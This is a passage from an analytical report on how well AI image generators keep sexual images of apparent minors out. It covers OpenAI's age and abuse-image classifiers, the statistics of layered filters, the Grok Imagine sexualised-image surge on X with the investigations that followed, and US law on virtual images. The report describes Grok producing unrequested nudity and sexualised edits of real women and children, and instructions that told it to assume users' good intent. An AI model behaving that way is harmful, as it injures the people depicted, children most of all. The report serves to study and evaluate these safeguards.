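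The last check is on accounts. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation*, the company monitors its services for attempts to sexualise children and uses its own models to find them sooner. In November 2026 it added a ChatGPT warning that interrupts such attempts and directs users to help. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI then removes the conversation and suspends access for 24 hours, and that repeated violations can lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities. But Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*, which relies on OpenAI's help pages, found no standard length for the suspension. It also notes that users can appeal, and that the new measures cover personal accounts but not business or school accounts.

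Appeals matter more here than with a blocked picture, because a customer whose account OpenAI suspends stands accused of looking for abuse images.

### Two tests of an under-18 classifier

The classifier that recognises children in uploaded pictures is the closest thing to an age filter that OpenAI has published detailed results for. It sorts each picture into one of three groups: a photorealistic child, a photorealistic adult, or no photorealistic person. If a picture shows both a child and an adult, the correct label is "child".

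OpenAI tested the classifier on nearly 4,000 pictures. Recall was 97% for the 1,113 photorealistic children, and precision was 80%, so one in five of the pictures labelled as photorealistic children was something else. For the 919 photorealistic adults, recall was 77.6%. OpenAI had tuned the classifier to label borderline cases as "child", and acknowledges that the classifier may flag adults who look young.

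The card doesn't include the number of adults the classifier mislabelled as children, but the other figures narrow it down. The classifier detected 99% of the photorealistic people, so it can have missed only about 20. Nearly all of the adults it got wrong must therefore have been labelled as children. That is 20% to 22% of adults, or around 200 people.

OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes an earlier test of the classifier on which OpenAI based this one. It used 4,974 pictures. The earlier version caught 1,555 of 1,589 realistic children and wrongly flagged 36 of 1,370 realistic adults. (The card's accuracy figures for its two groups of adults seem to have changed places, so the percentages below come from the counts.)

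| | Sora, December 2024 | 4o image generation, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic children caught | 97.9% | 97% |
| Share of "child" labels that were correct | 81% | 80% |
| Realistic adults labelled as children | 2.6% | about 20–22% |

The first two rows are almost the same, but the classifiers made different kinds of mistakes. In the Sora test, 323 of the 366 wrong flags were drawn or animated children. The classifier had correctly found a child in these pictures, but OpenAI counted the flags as errors because it wanted to allow such pictures if they weren't sexual. In the 4o test, roughly 200 of about 270 wrong flags were adults. A company that compared the two classifiers only by precision and recall would think them equally good, but in an explicit mode the Sora classifier might refuse one adult in 38 and the 4o classifier one in five.

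The newer classifier flagged adults about eight times as often as the older one but caught slightly fewer children. This is odd, because a more cautious threshold should catch more. The most likely explanation is that the second test was harder, with more older teenagers and young-looking adults, but OpenAI doesn't give the ages of the people in either test.

OpenAI also used the Sora classifier's results differently from how an explicit mode would. If the classifier found that a text request involved someone under 18, the system applied much stricter limits on sexual and violent content rather than refusing the video. If the classifier missed the child, the ordinary limits on nudity still applied.

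### The sexual-content figures from 2026

The Images 2.5 card, from September 2026, gives results for each kind of forbidden content. For sexual content, 89.1% of the prompts were blocked with the main version of the generator, 10.4% produced an acceptable picture, and 0.52% produced a forbidden picture that would have reached the user. With the older Images 2.0, forbidden pictures would have reached the user 2.07% of the time.

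The 0.52% figure comes from prompts that OpenAI wrote to provoke forbidden pictures, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary requests go wrong. It also isn't specific to minors, because pictures of nude adults break OpenAI's rules too and the results don't separate the two. OpenAI says it runs several further evaluations for high-risk categories involving minors, but the card doesn't include their results.

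The drop from 2.07% to 0.52% is also weak evidence of improvement. The card doesn't give the number of sexual prompts, but every percentage for sexual content fits a set of 193, in which 0.52% is one picture and 2.07% is four. With one failure in 193 attempts, the true rate could easily be 2%. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in how often users were shown forbidden pictures was statistically significant.

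Blocking mattered much more for sexual content than for the other categories. For hateful content, 87.7% of the prompts led to an acceptable picture and 11.9% to a block. For violence, the figures were 83.1% and 16.3%. An explicit mode would have to allow nude pictures of adults but still block those of anyone who looks under 18. The test counts both kinds of picture as failures, so it can't show how well the filters would tell them apart.

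Neither of the 2026 cards gives a figure for over-blocking, though earlier cards did. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports that, in testing, the filters stopped 96.0% of forbidden videos with adult nudity or sexual content that did not use a real person's likeness, and wrongly stopped 3.8% of the harmless videos in the same category. Customers of an explicit mode would notice over-blocking first, and a company can make almost any filter look safe by omitting the over-blocking rate.

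### The classifier of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that looks for CSAM in pictures, including those that aren't on any fingerprint list. It separately flags pictures that may be AI-generated. NCMEC helped train and evaluate the classifier. According to Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, it gives each picture a risk score, which helps reviewers decide what to look at first.

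The classifier is free, but OpenAI must approve each organisation that uses it. *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), by ROOST, a non-profit that makes moderation software, says that applicants must be able to review flagged pictures and report them to NCMEC. This condition seems sensible given Amazon's million unreviewed reports.

OpenAI compared the classifier with its existing tool on pictures that users had uploaded, and estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer pictures while finding roughly the same number of abuse images. According to news reports, flagged pictures were about twice as likely to show abuse. This is the same result, because if 52 flagged pictures include as many abuse images as 100 did before, each is about 1.9 times (1/0.52) as likely to show abuse.

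Newsroom America reports one result from each of three companies that tried the classifier early. At fal, which runs image and video models for other developers, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases in which drawings or animations sexualised children.

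These results are not enough to calculate an error rate. The figure from fal is the precision for only the highest-scoring pictures, so it doesn't show how many abuse images scored lower. A ban depends on a company's own rules and on what else the user did. The 90% is a recall, which is impressive given how much trouble Civitai's moderators have with drawn figures. But a classifier that flagged every anime picture would have a recall of 100%, so judging the result also requires knowing how many innocent drawings were flagged in SafetyKit's test.

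OpenAI (2026) published a model card for the classifier, covering its performance for different demographic groups and its known limitations. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, call this a rare move. Several of them had asked for such cards earlier the same year, in an article by François and colleagues that counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse images. François and colleagues saw little incentive for a company to publish a rigorous analysis, because there were so few sellers and buyers and the test data is illegal to possess.

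The results on uploads may not carry over to an explicit mode. Most pictures people upload to a chatbot are probably things like documents, pets and holiday photos, which a classifier can easily rule out. In an explicit mode, nearly every picture shows a naked person, so there are few such easy cases. The result from fal may be the most relevant, since its customers generate pictures and videos, but it covers only one company.

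Developers who don't have access to the new classifier can use OpenAI's free moderation tool, which gives scores for 13 kinds of harmful content. The category for sexual content covers text and pictures, but the one for sexual content involving minors covers only text. According to OpenAI's documentation, the tool returns a score of zero for text-only categories if a developer submits only a picture. A developer who built an explicit mode around this tool could use it to identify sexual pictures, but not to check whether the people in them looked under 18. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* warns that the tool is no substitute for dedicated CSAM detection.

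Even with text, the tool scores lower on sexual content involving minors (0.872) than on sexual content in general (0.950). These scores, from OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), summarise precision across all levels of recall, and a perfect score is 1. Part of the gap may come from the test data, because scores on this measure tend to be lower for rarer categories.

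### One filter instead of two

Suppose a nudity filter misses 2% of nude pictures and an age filter misses 3% of figures who look under 18. OpenAI's tests suggest these assumed rates are realistic. Sora's checks missed 2.4% of nude and suggestive test cases, Sora 2's missed 4.0% of adult sexual content without a real person's likeness, and the 4o classifier missed 3% of children.

If a company bans nudity, a nude picture of someone who looks under 18 reaches the user only if both filters miss it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of that is

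0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006

or 0.06%. Out of 10,000 such pictures, six get through. If the company allows nudity, the age filter has to catch all 10,000 by itself. It misses 3%, so 300 get through. The age filter is exactly as good as before, but the company now delivers 50 times as many forbidden pictures.

To get back to six, the company would need an age filter that catches 99.94% of youthful-looking figures. The better of OpenAI's two published results is 97.9%. Proving that a filter catches 99.94% would also be hard, because the company would have to test about 5,000 pictures of such figures without a single miss, whereas the 4o test included 1,113 children. The 5,000 figure comes from the rule of thumb in the experiment on removing children from training data, which is to divide roughly three by the failure rate.

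A poorly designed explicit mode could let through more than the 3% that the age check misses. To save computing power, a company might run the age check only on pictures the nudity filter has flagged. Then the 2% of nude pictures the nudity filter misses never reach the age check, and the total share that gets through is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or 4.9%. The company can avoid this by checking every picture for age. That would also block innocent pictures of children, but an explicit mode has no need for those.

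### How independent the filters are

The figure of 0.06% assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes. The Images 2.0 card reports what each layer missed and what both missed, so this kind of assumption can be tested there. The reasoning model missed 87 of the 685 forbidden pictures and the prompt check missed 156. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have missed about 20 of the same pictures, but they missed 27. In thinking mode, the expected number was 56 and the actual number was 58. The mistakes of these two layers therefore overlapped only a little more than they would have by chance.

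The Sora system card, by contrast, shows little gain from adding a second check. Checks on the input stopped 97.25% of the test cases involving nudity or suggestive content, and adding checks on the finished video raised this to 97.59%. Two equally good filters with independent errors would have stopped more than 99.9%. However, OpenAI used only about 200 examples for each category, so the output checks stopped only about one more case. Some of the prompts that got through may also have led to harmless videos, which an output check should let pass.

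In the Images 2.0 test, one layer checked the prompt and the other checked the picture, but a nudity filter and an age filter both check the finished picture. Dim light, an unusual angle or a painterly style could easily cause both to fail. If the age filter misses 30% of the pictures that the nudity filter missed, instead of 3%, then 0.6% of forbidden pictures get through when nudity is banned, ten times as many as if the two filters' errors were independent.

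A rate of 0.6% with both filters would be a fifth of the 3% that get through when nudity is allowed. Even if the age filter missed every picture that the nudity filter missed, only 2% would get through. Adding a second filter can't let more pictures through, so only the size of its benefit is uncertain.

The calculation doesn't fit OpenAI's own products perfectly. They allow innocent pictures of children, so an age filter can't block a picture just because it shows a child. The second filter has to detect both the child and the sexual content. If it relies on the same signs of nudity as the first filter, the two will probably miss many of the same pictures. The calculation works better for a generator that doesn't allow pictures of children at all.

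### A million explicit pictures

If a service with an explicit mode made a million explicit pictures, and 1% of them showed someone who looks under 18, an age filter with the 4o classifier's error rates would catch 9,700 of those 10,000 pictures and miss 300. The 1% is an assumption, since OpenAI's system cards contain no data for estimating it.

The other 990,000 pictures show people who look like adults. The filter misclassifies 20% to 22% of them as showing children, so it wrongly blocks about 200,000 to 220,000. Fewer than one in 20 of the blocked pictures show someone who looks under 18.

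The service delivers a little under 800,000 pictures, and about one in 2,600 shows a youthful-looking figure. A customer who makes 20 pictures a day would receive such a picture without asking for it once in a little over four months, on average.

With the error rates from the Sora test, the filter would miss about 210 pictures and wrongly block 26,000. That may be an excellent tradeoff if the service's pictures resemble those in the Sora test. If they are more like those in the 4o test, the outcome would probably be closer to the first result.

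The 4o classifier misses more pictures as the share of youthful-looking figures rises. It misses 30 if the share is 0.1% and 1,500 if it is 5%, while the number of adults it wrongly blocks hardly changes. The company can therefore prevent many misses by making its generator draw older-looking people.

The company could have people review the blocked pictures and release the harmless ones. At 30 seconds each, about 230,000 pictures would take some 1,900 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person. The reviewers would spend nearly all of that time looking at naked adults, and they would not see the 300 missed pictures that the filter let through. It would also be unfair to penalize customers whose pictures the age filter blocked, because more than 95% of those pictures would show someone who looked like an adult.

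### From uploads to generated nudes

OpenAI built the 4o classifier to keep people from editing photographs of children. If a company used it to check generated nudes instead, the error rates could be higher or lower than the published ones.

The 97% is an average over children of all ages. If four-fifths of the children in the test were under 13 and the classifier caught 99.5% of those, it would have needed to catch only 87% of the teenagers to reach 97% overall. In an explicit mode, the figures who look under 18 are probably mostly teenagers, because they tend to appear when the generator tries to draw a young adult and gets the age slightly wrong. At 87%, the filter would miss 1,300 of the 10,000 pictures instead of 300.

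The estimate for adults could be too high if OpenAI chose many young-looking adults for its test, because the classifier would do better on an ordinary mix of ages. It could be too low because generators tend to draw people in their twenties and thirties, and customers of an explicit mode may ask for the younger end of that range. In the Sora card, OpenAI also acknowledges that age classifiers may systematically underestimate the ages of people from some racial groups, so a service could refuse adults from those groups more often.

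A company could estimate how often its filter wrongly blocks adults by generating nude pictures of people who clearly look 30, which is lawful, and counting how many the filter blocks. It can't simply run the same test with nude figures who look 16, because making them may be a crime. It could test the filter on pictures of clothed teenagers instead, as Creţu and colleagues used glasses in place of sexual content, but nudity removes clothing as a clue to age and often brings different poses and lighting. For real abuse images, a developer can get help from an organisation such as NCMEC, as OpenAI did with its new classifier. Those images show real children, though, and a filter may respond differently to a generated figure whose face looks 16 and whose body looks 25.

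## Grok Imagine: failures in a product that allowed sexual images

OpenAI's error rates come from generators that block sexual content. Grok Imagine, an image and video generator from Elon Musk's company xAI, has allowed sexual content since August 2025, when xAI introduced a "spicy" mode that could produce full nudity. People use Grok Imagine through the app and website of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok also has an account on X, a social network in the same group of companies, where it makes pictures at users' request and posts them publicly. In January 2026 several governments began investigating because the account had posted sexualised pictures of women and children.

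### Spicy mode and xAI's written rules

Spicy mode sometimes added nudity that users had not requested. A reporter for The Verge chose it for a harmless prompt and got topless videos of a famous singer on the first try, according to *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, a commentary from January 2026. People suing xAI in California allege that the mode almost always showed women topless, whether or not the user had asked for nudity, as Gantert (2026) reports in *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok’s ‘Spicy Mode’ And Sexual Deepfakes*.

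This makes the age limit harder to enforce. The generator chose both the nudity and the figure's apparent age, so the prompt contained nothing for a check to detect.

Within weeks of the launch, the Consumer Federation of America and 15 other organisations asked the Federal Trade Commission and every state attorney general to investigate. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Consumer advocates demand probe into xAI's Grok Imagine platform*, their main concern was fake nudes of real people, but they also warned of an urgent risk to children.

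xAI's acceptable use policy forbids sexualising or exploiting children, as Asianet Newsable reported. The company also publishes the standing instructions that it gives Grok before any user's request. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* describes the version in force during the January scandal. Its highest-priority rules forbid helping anyone who "clearly" intends to create CSAM or otherwise exploit children. But they also tell the model to "assume good intent" and not to make worst-case assumptions without evidence. They add that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean that someone is under age.

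That last statement is true, and it has some merit for a text chatbot. Many people call grown women girls, and 18- and 19-year-olds are teenagers. A chatbot that treated these words as warning signs would struggle to discuss a girls' football team. But an image generator has to draw a person who looks a particular age. If a figure were equally likely to be any age from 13 to 19, the chance of her being under 18 would be five in seven, or 71%. If the generator gives the user the benefit of the doubt, a later check has to catch any figure who looks 15.

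The ban also depends on what the user clearly intends, but a prompt with no such intention can still produce a picture of someone who looks young. The instructions may not have been the only safeguard, and nobody has published a test of how much they affected Grok's pictures. Riana Pfefferkorn, who had criticised the reporting of Amazon's data, told PBS that she couldn't see what Grok's internal safety systems were. She added that effective safeguards are hard to build even for a company acting in good faith.

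In September 2025, before the scandal, Business Insider reported that twelve current and former xAI workers had regularly come across sexually explicit material involving child abuse while working on Grok. NCMEC told the same outlet that xAI had filed no reports of CSAM in 2024, a year in which NCMEC received 67,000 reports involving generative AI. *Grok Can't Apologize* relays both findings. The 2024 figure predates spicy mode, and xAI may have filed no reports because it found nothing or because it barely looked. The workers' accounts make the first explanation harder to believe, though some may describe events after 2024.

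### The surge on X

Padilla writes in *Will Musk’s Grok Be Held Accountable for Flood of Sexualized, Fake Images* that on Christmas Eve 2025 Musk encouraged X users to try a new feature that let them edit any picture on X with one click. Its use took off on 29 December, and two days later Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

In the nine days from 31 December, Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), used software to sort 525,000 of these images and checked a selection by eye. It conservatively estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women. For comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes had 43,000 videos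 at its peak.

Strangers made many of the requests. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account. About 95% were replies, and in nearly all of those the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. Grok then posted the altered picture in the same public conversation, where the person pictured and her friends could see it.

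### Edited photographs and invented figures

Altering a photograph of a real child is a different failure from generating a new figure who looks like one, because the child in the photograph has a real age and the altered picture humiliates her. The company can also protect her by examining the original photograph before its model draws anything. The original often shows her face clearly and may include clues to her age, such as a school uniform. If a company goes further than OpenAI's early ban on editing realistic pictures of children and refuses to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph, it doesn't have to judge age at all.

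None of this helps with an invented figure. There is no original photograph to examine and no one whose consent is needed, so a rule that protects "real people" doesn't apply.

On X, the documented cases involving children were mostly edits of photographs. Bouchaud manually reviewed pictures of young people in minimal clothing and the requests that produced them. In most cases, teenagers had posted pictures of themselves, and other users then asked Grok to sexualise those pictures. There were too few cases to estimate the proportion across the whole site.

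### How the Center counted

The most widely quoted figures come from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit that studies online abuse. It estimates that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

The Center drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made on X in that period. Software classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as showing photorealistic people in sexual situations or in revealing clothes, including underwear and swimwear. The researchers also used software to help find possible images of children, then checked these themselves and counted 101 in which the person was clearly under 18.

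They then scaled up. Each image in the sample stands for about 231 images on X, so the estimate for children is

101 × 231 ≈ 23,300

A different random sample would have given a slightly different count. For a rare event like this, the usual 95% margin is about twice the square root of the count, or 20 images either way. Chance alone therefore gives a range of roughly 81 to 121 images in the sample, or about 19,000 to 28,000 on X. The margin for the 3 million sexualised images is proportionally smaller, at about 30,000 or 1%, because the count is much larger.

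The software's mistakes matter more for the larger figure. The Center gives its accuracy as an F1 score of 95%, a measure that combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The true number of sexualised images is the number flagged, multiplied by precision and divided by recall. If both are 95%, wrong flags and missed images cancel out and the estimate is correct. But an F1 score of 95% is also possible with perfect recall and 90.5% precision, or with perfect precision and 90.5% recall. The true total could therefore be anywhere from 2.7 to 3.3 million, even if the software did as well on this sample as in its accuracy test. That margin is ten times the sampling margin. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also advises some caution because software sorted the images.

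A spokesperson later told South West Londoner that the estimates came from a "manually reviewed" sample (*Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*). In its own account, the Center mentions manual review only for determining the age of apparent children.

The estimate for children probably undercounts figures who might look under 18. The reviewers could remove adults the software had wrongly flagged, but they couldn't add children it had missed. If the software found only 80% of the children, the total would be about 29,000. The reviewers also counted only people who were "clearly" under 18, so a figure who could pass for 17 or 23 would normally not be among the 101. They may have counted some adults as under 18, since even doctors misjudge the ages of older teenagers, but the strict wording should have kept such mistakes rare.

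The 23,000 images also don't represent 23,000 children, because several users could ask for different edits of the same photograph. Bouchaud found multiple requests under a single teenager's post. The Center didn't examine the prompts or the original photographs, so it couldn't tell edited photographs from fully generated images or say how many people had consented.

About one in 129 of the sexualised images in the Center's sample showed a child. This is close to the 1% assumed in the calculation about a million explicit pictures, but most of the sexualised images were not fully explicit, many were edits of real photographs, and some users were deliberately targeting children. So the share of spicy-mode pictures that show youthful-looking figures could be much higher or lower.

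### What AI Forensics found

Bouchaud also collected 20,000 images that Grok had posted between 25 December and 1 January, mostly before the peak. Google's Gemini model was used to label whether each image showed a person, what that person was wearing and how old they looked. It labelled 53% of the images as showing people in minimal clothing, and a manual check of 100 images supported its labels for clothing and gender.

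Gemini estimated that 2% of the images, or about 400, showed someone who looked 18 or younger. That group includes 18-year-olds, who are adults, and most of the images weren't sexualised. Bouchaud reviewed these images by hand and identified 30 that showed young women or girls in minimal clothing, some of them small children.

Thirty images in 20,000 is 0.15%, less than a third of the Center's 0.5%. At that rate, the full 4.6 million images would include about 7,000 such images instead of 23,000. The two studies covered different days, and the Center also counted images of people in sexual poses or situations who weren't wearing minimal clothing. Bouchaud's collection, though unfiltered, wasn't a random sample of everything Grok posted. Gemini may also have classified some teenagers as 19 or older, and those images would not have been checked manually.

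The median apparent age was 22.5 for the women and 31.5 for the men. In the simple model of how viewers judge age, with a standard deviation of three years, about 7% of viewers would take a figure with an average apparent age of 22.5 for a minor. That share would be higher for the half of the women who looked younger. Even without the 30 clear cases, many of Grok's pictures showed people near the age at which viewers disagree about whether someone is an adult.

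By 13 and 14 January, the share of images with people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). X had restricted the feature to paying users by then. Verified users made 22% of the images before this change and practically all of them afterwards, so the change in users may partly explain the drop. AI Forensics still took it as a sign that X had introduced some safeguards.

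AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations from Grok's own app and website and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some pictures showed people who the researchers suspected were minors. As of 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding such pictures from Grok Imagine, and it reported them to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organisation that handles reports of CSAM.

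These findings bear most directly on an explicit mode, but they are much less precise than the ones from X. AI Forensics doesn't say how many suspected minors there were or how many of them were invented.

### Musk's denial and the legal line

Musk said in January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* set this denial against the Center's figures, but the conflict is limited, because Musk spoke only of nakedness and of what he knew, while the Center counted swimwear as sexualised. A picture could therefore be among the 23,000 without showing nudity or being illegal. The Center's researchers also took steps to avoid viewing CSAM, so the count may leave out the worst images.

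The IWF's evidence was closer to the legal question. On 8 January it announced that its analysts had found imagery of children aged 11 to 13 that was criminal under UK law and appeared to come from Grok. Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) adds that users of a dark web forum had boasted of making such images with Grok Imagine. Offenders' boasts are weak proof of which program made an image, so the link to Grok is tentative. Still, this finding concerned illegal images and the product with the explicit mode, while the Center's count can't establish whether the images it covered were illegal or came from that product.

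Many news reports also quoted an apology from Grok for a picture posted on 28 December, which the apology said showed two girls with estimated ages of 12 to 16. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026) explains that a user had asked the chatbot to write it and that xAI itself had said nothing. A chatbot will usually write an apology on request, so this one isn't an admission by the company or reliable evidence of what went wrong.

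The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images* describes a user asking Grok how old the people in some of its bikini pictures were. Grok estimated that they were roughly 15 to 18 and added that one can't be certain from looks alone. xAI could have had a model make the same estimate before Grok posted the pictures, and blocked any picture showing someone whose estimated age range went below 18. This check would not have caught every case, but xAI already had software that could attempt it.

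### What the company changed

The company's first responses included an automatic reply to Reuters that read "Legacy Media Lies". An xAI employee wrote on X that the team was looking into tightening its safeguards further, according to Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026). On 3 January X's safety team threatened users who asked for illegal pictures with suspension and legal action. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) points out that X did not say it would change Grok.

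X limited image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January (reports differ on the date). This considerably reduced the number of pictures, and payment records might help the police trace an offender. But subscribers could still make the same pictures.

On 14 January X announced that it had introduced technical measures to stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* recounts that in early February Reuters could still get sexualised pictures from Grok, even after telling it that the people shown had not consented. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that in June WIRED found dozens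 of sexualised deepfakes through public links to Grok's website.

Accounts differ on how far the January restrictions reached. Conger and colleagues reported that they did not extend to Grok's app or website. The British media regulator Ofcom said in an October 2026 update that the company also blocked pictures of real people in revealing clothes on the standalone service around that time. The company may have introduced these restrictions at different times or in different countries, or they may have often failed.

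These measures all concerned real people, so they could reduce the abuse of children's photographs but would not affect images of an invented figure who looks 16. For such figures, X's announcement contained only a general statement that the company had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation.

By November 2026 the company was describing a broader system. Gantert reports that it told reporters that automated screening reviews every prompt before generation and every finished image, and that people who made forbidden pictures had deliberately worked around its safeguards. AI Forensics disputes the claim about workarounds for the surge on X, where it found that simple requests had been enough. A filter could also review every image and still miss half of all youthful-looking figures. Without knowing the filter's recall and rate of over-blocking, outsiders can't compare it even roughly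 with OpenAI's filters.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists the duties in question, which include assessing risks before making significant changes to a service and removing illegal content quickly. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October it said that it had gathered extensive evidence and would decide whether X had complied. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it will send X a provisional decision and give it a chance to respond, so a final ruling may not come soon.

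Ofcom could investigate the altered photographs on X, but not the making of illegal images on the standalone Grok service, where spicy mode ran, because it found gaps in how the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots. After further talks with Ofcom, the company stopped people with British internet addresses from making, viewing or sharing pornography with Grok's image generator. Ofcom had asked for this to keep pornography away from children. The block also removes much of the problem of nude figures who look young, at least for UK users who don't disguise their location.

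The European Commission's investigation of X falls under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content. On 8 January the Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. AI Forensics noted that the Act did not then cover Grok's website and apps, a gap similar to the one in Britain. An EU prohibition followed. French authorities opened their own investigation on 2 January, and Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok.

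Virginia and Oregon became the first US states to sue, on 23 November 2026. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought xAI that February and renamed its AI business SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. According to AP's *Virginia files 'spicy mode' lawsuit against Elon Musk's businesses*, Virginia accuses the company of removing standard safeguards to attract users and of misleading the public about those that remained. Its complaint quotes the instructions about good intent and the words "teenage" and "girl". Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law.

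No court has ruled on these allegations, and both states rely heavily on news reports. The states are also suing over what the companies told consumers, so they could win by showing that the promises were false, without a court deciding how old a generated figure looked. More than a dozen private lawsuits are pending. In September a judge in California refused to pause a proposed class action or move it to Texas.

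In July the company also sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of making CSAM with Grok, the first case of its kind, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. By November it was suing at least two users. Someone who deliberately makes such material is responsible for it, but this doesn't settle what the company owed to the children in the pictures or explain a youthful-looking figure that nobody requested.

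### How much the explicit mode contributed

Photo editing probably contributed more to the surge on X than spicy mode did. Spicy mode had existed for more than four months when the number of images on X rose fourteenfold, just after one-click editing launched and Musk promoted it. Most of the pictures that the studies counted showed people in swimwear or underwear, which a filter that blocked only nudity would have let through. The share of pictures showing minimal clothing also fell sharply in January, while Grok's website kept producing explicit ones.

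This evidence is limited, however, because researchers could count what Grok posted on X but not what people made privately. Spicy mode may have been producing such pictures steadily since August. Both products may also reflect the same permissive attitude. A company that sells sexual images has a reason to instruct its model not to treat users with suspicion, and those instructions could have affected how Grok handled photographs too.

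Public posting made the harm worse and made it visible. Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, argues that the company shares responsibility because it chose to connect the generator directly to a social network, unlike most other image generators. Each new picture also showed other users what Grok would generate. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d* notes that people abused ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana far less visibly, and suggests that even basic filters work. That may well be right, but neither product automatically posts its pictures on a social network, so some of the difference could be that outsiders see less of the abuse.

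Better filters would have prevented much of the harm to children on X. If the company had checked every picture with an age filter that caught 97% of children, as OpenAI's 4o classifier did in testing, about 700 of the Center's estimated 23,300 pictures of children would have got through. If the filter had caught only 87%, the figure used earlier for teenagers, about 3,000 would have. A filter with the 4o classifier's error rates would also have blocked 600,000 or more sexualised pictures of adults. Few people would regret that loss, since X soon tried to stop most such pictures itself.

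The loss would matter far more in spicy mode. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) cites a report that sexual uses make up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. If an age filter refused one adult in five there, it would affect a large part of the business. That would give the company a strong incentive to loosen the filter, and outsiders would have trouble noticing, because nobody sees a count of the young-looking figures it lets through.

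## Laws that judge an image by the age it appears to show

A company that loosens its age filter may also break the law, depending on where it operates. Suppose a customer asks an explicit mode for a photorealistic sexual picture of a 25-year-old woman, and the generator draws someone who looks 16. No real person is involved. The picture may be lawful in the United States, but it is very probably illegal in the United Kingdom, where the law goes by how old the figure appears to be. EU law also goes by apparent age, and since 2 December 2026 it has restricted the generator as well as the picture.

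### The American ban that failed

Until 1996, US federal law defined child pornography, the statutory term for CSAM, as images made with actual minors. Congress then extended the ban to any picture, including a computer-generated one, that "is, or appears to be, of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct". Congress was trying to outlaw "virtual" child pornography, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry on *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*. In that 2002 case, brought by a trade association for the adult-entertainment industry, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the extension.

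The First Amendment protects speech but not obscenity. A work is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court had removed protection from child sexual abuse images even when they are not obscene, because making them abuses a child and circulating them harms that child again. The 1996 ban didn't require obscenity, so the government had to rely on *Ferber*. The Court replied that *Ferber* was about how an image was made, and that nobody abuses a child to make a virtual one.

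*United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), a later appeal ruling reproduced by Law.co, reviews the government's four other arguments. The first was that offenders might use virtual images to seduce children, but the Court said the government can't ban speech fit for adults just because children might see it. The second was that the images might encourage abuse, but the government had shown only a remote connection. The third was that they might sustain the market for real abuse images. The Court found this implausible, since few producers would risk prison for abusing children if fictional pictures sold just as well. The fourth was that prosecutors might struggle to prove that a real image was real, but the Court answered that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a way to suppress unlawful speech.

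The justices were also concerned about ordinary films. Adult actors often play teenagers, so a ban on sexual images of anyone who "appears to be" a minor could have covered a film of *Romeo and Juliet*.

The ruling left in place a separate ban on editing innocent photographs of real children into sexual images, which the trade association had not challenged. The Court remarked that such pictures affect the interests of real children and so are closer to those in *Ferber*. The edited photographs of teenagers on X are therefore in a different legal position from images of an invented person who looks just as young.

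### What replaced it

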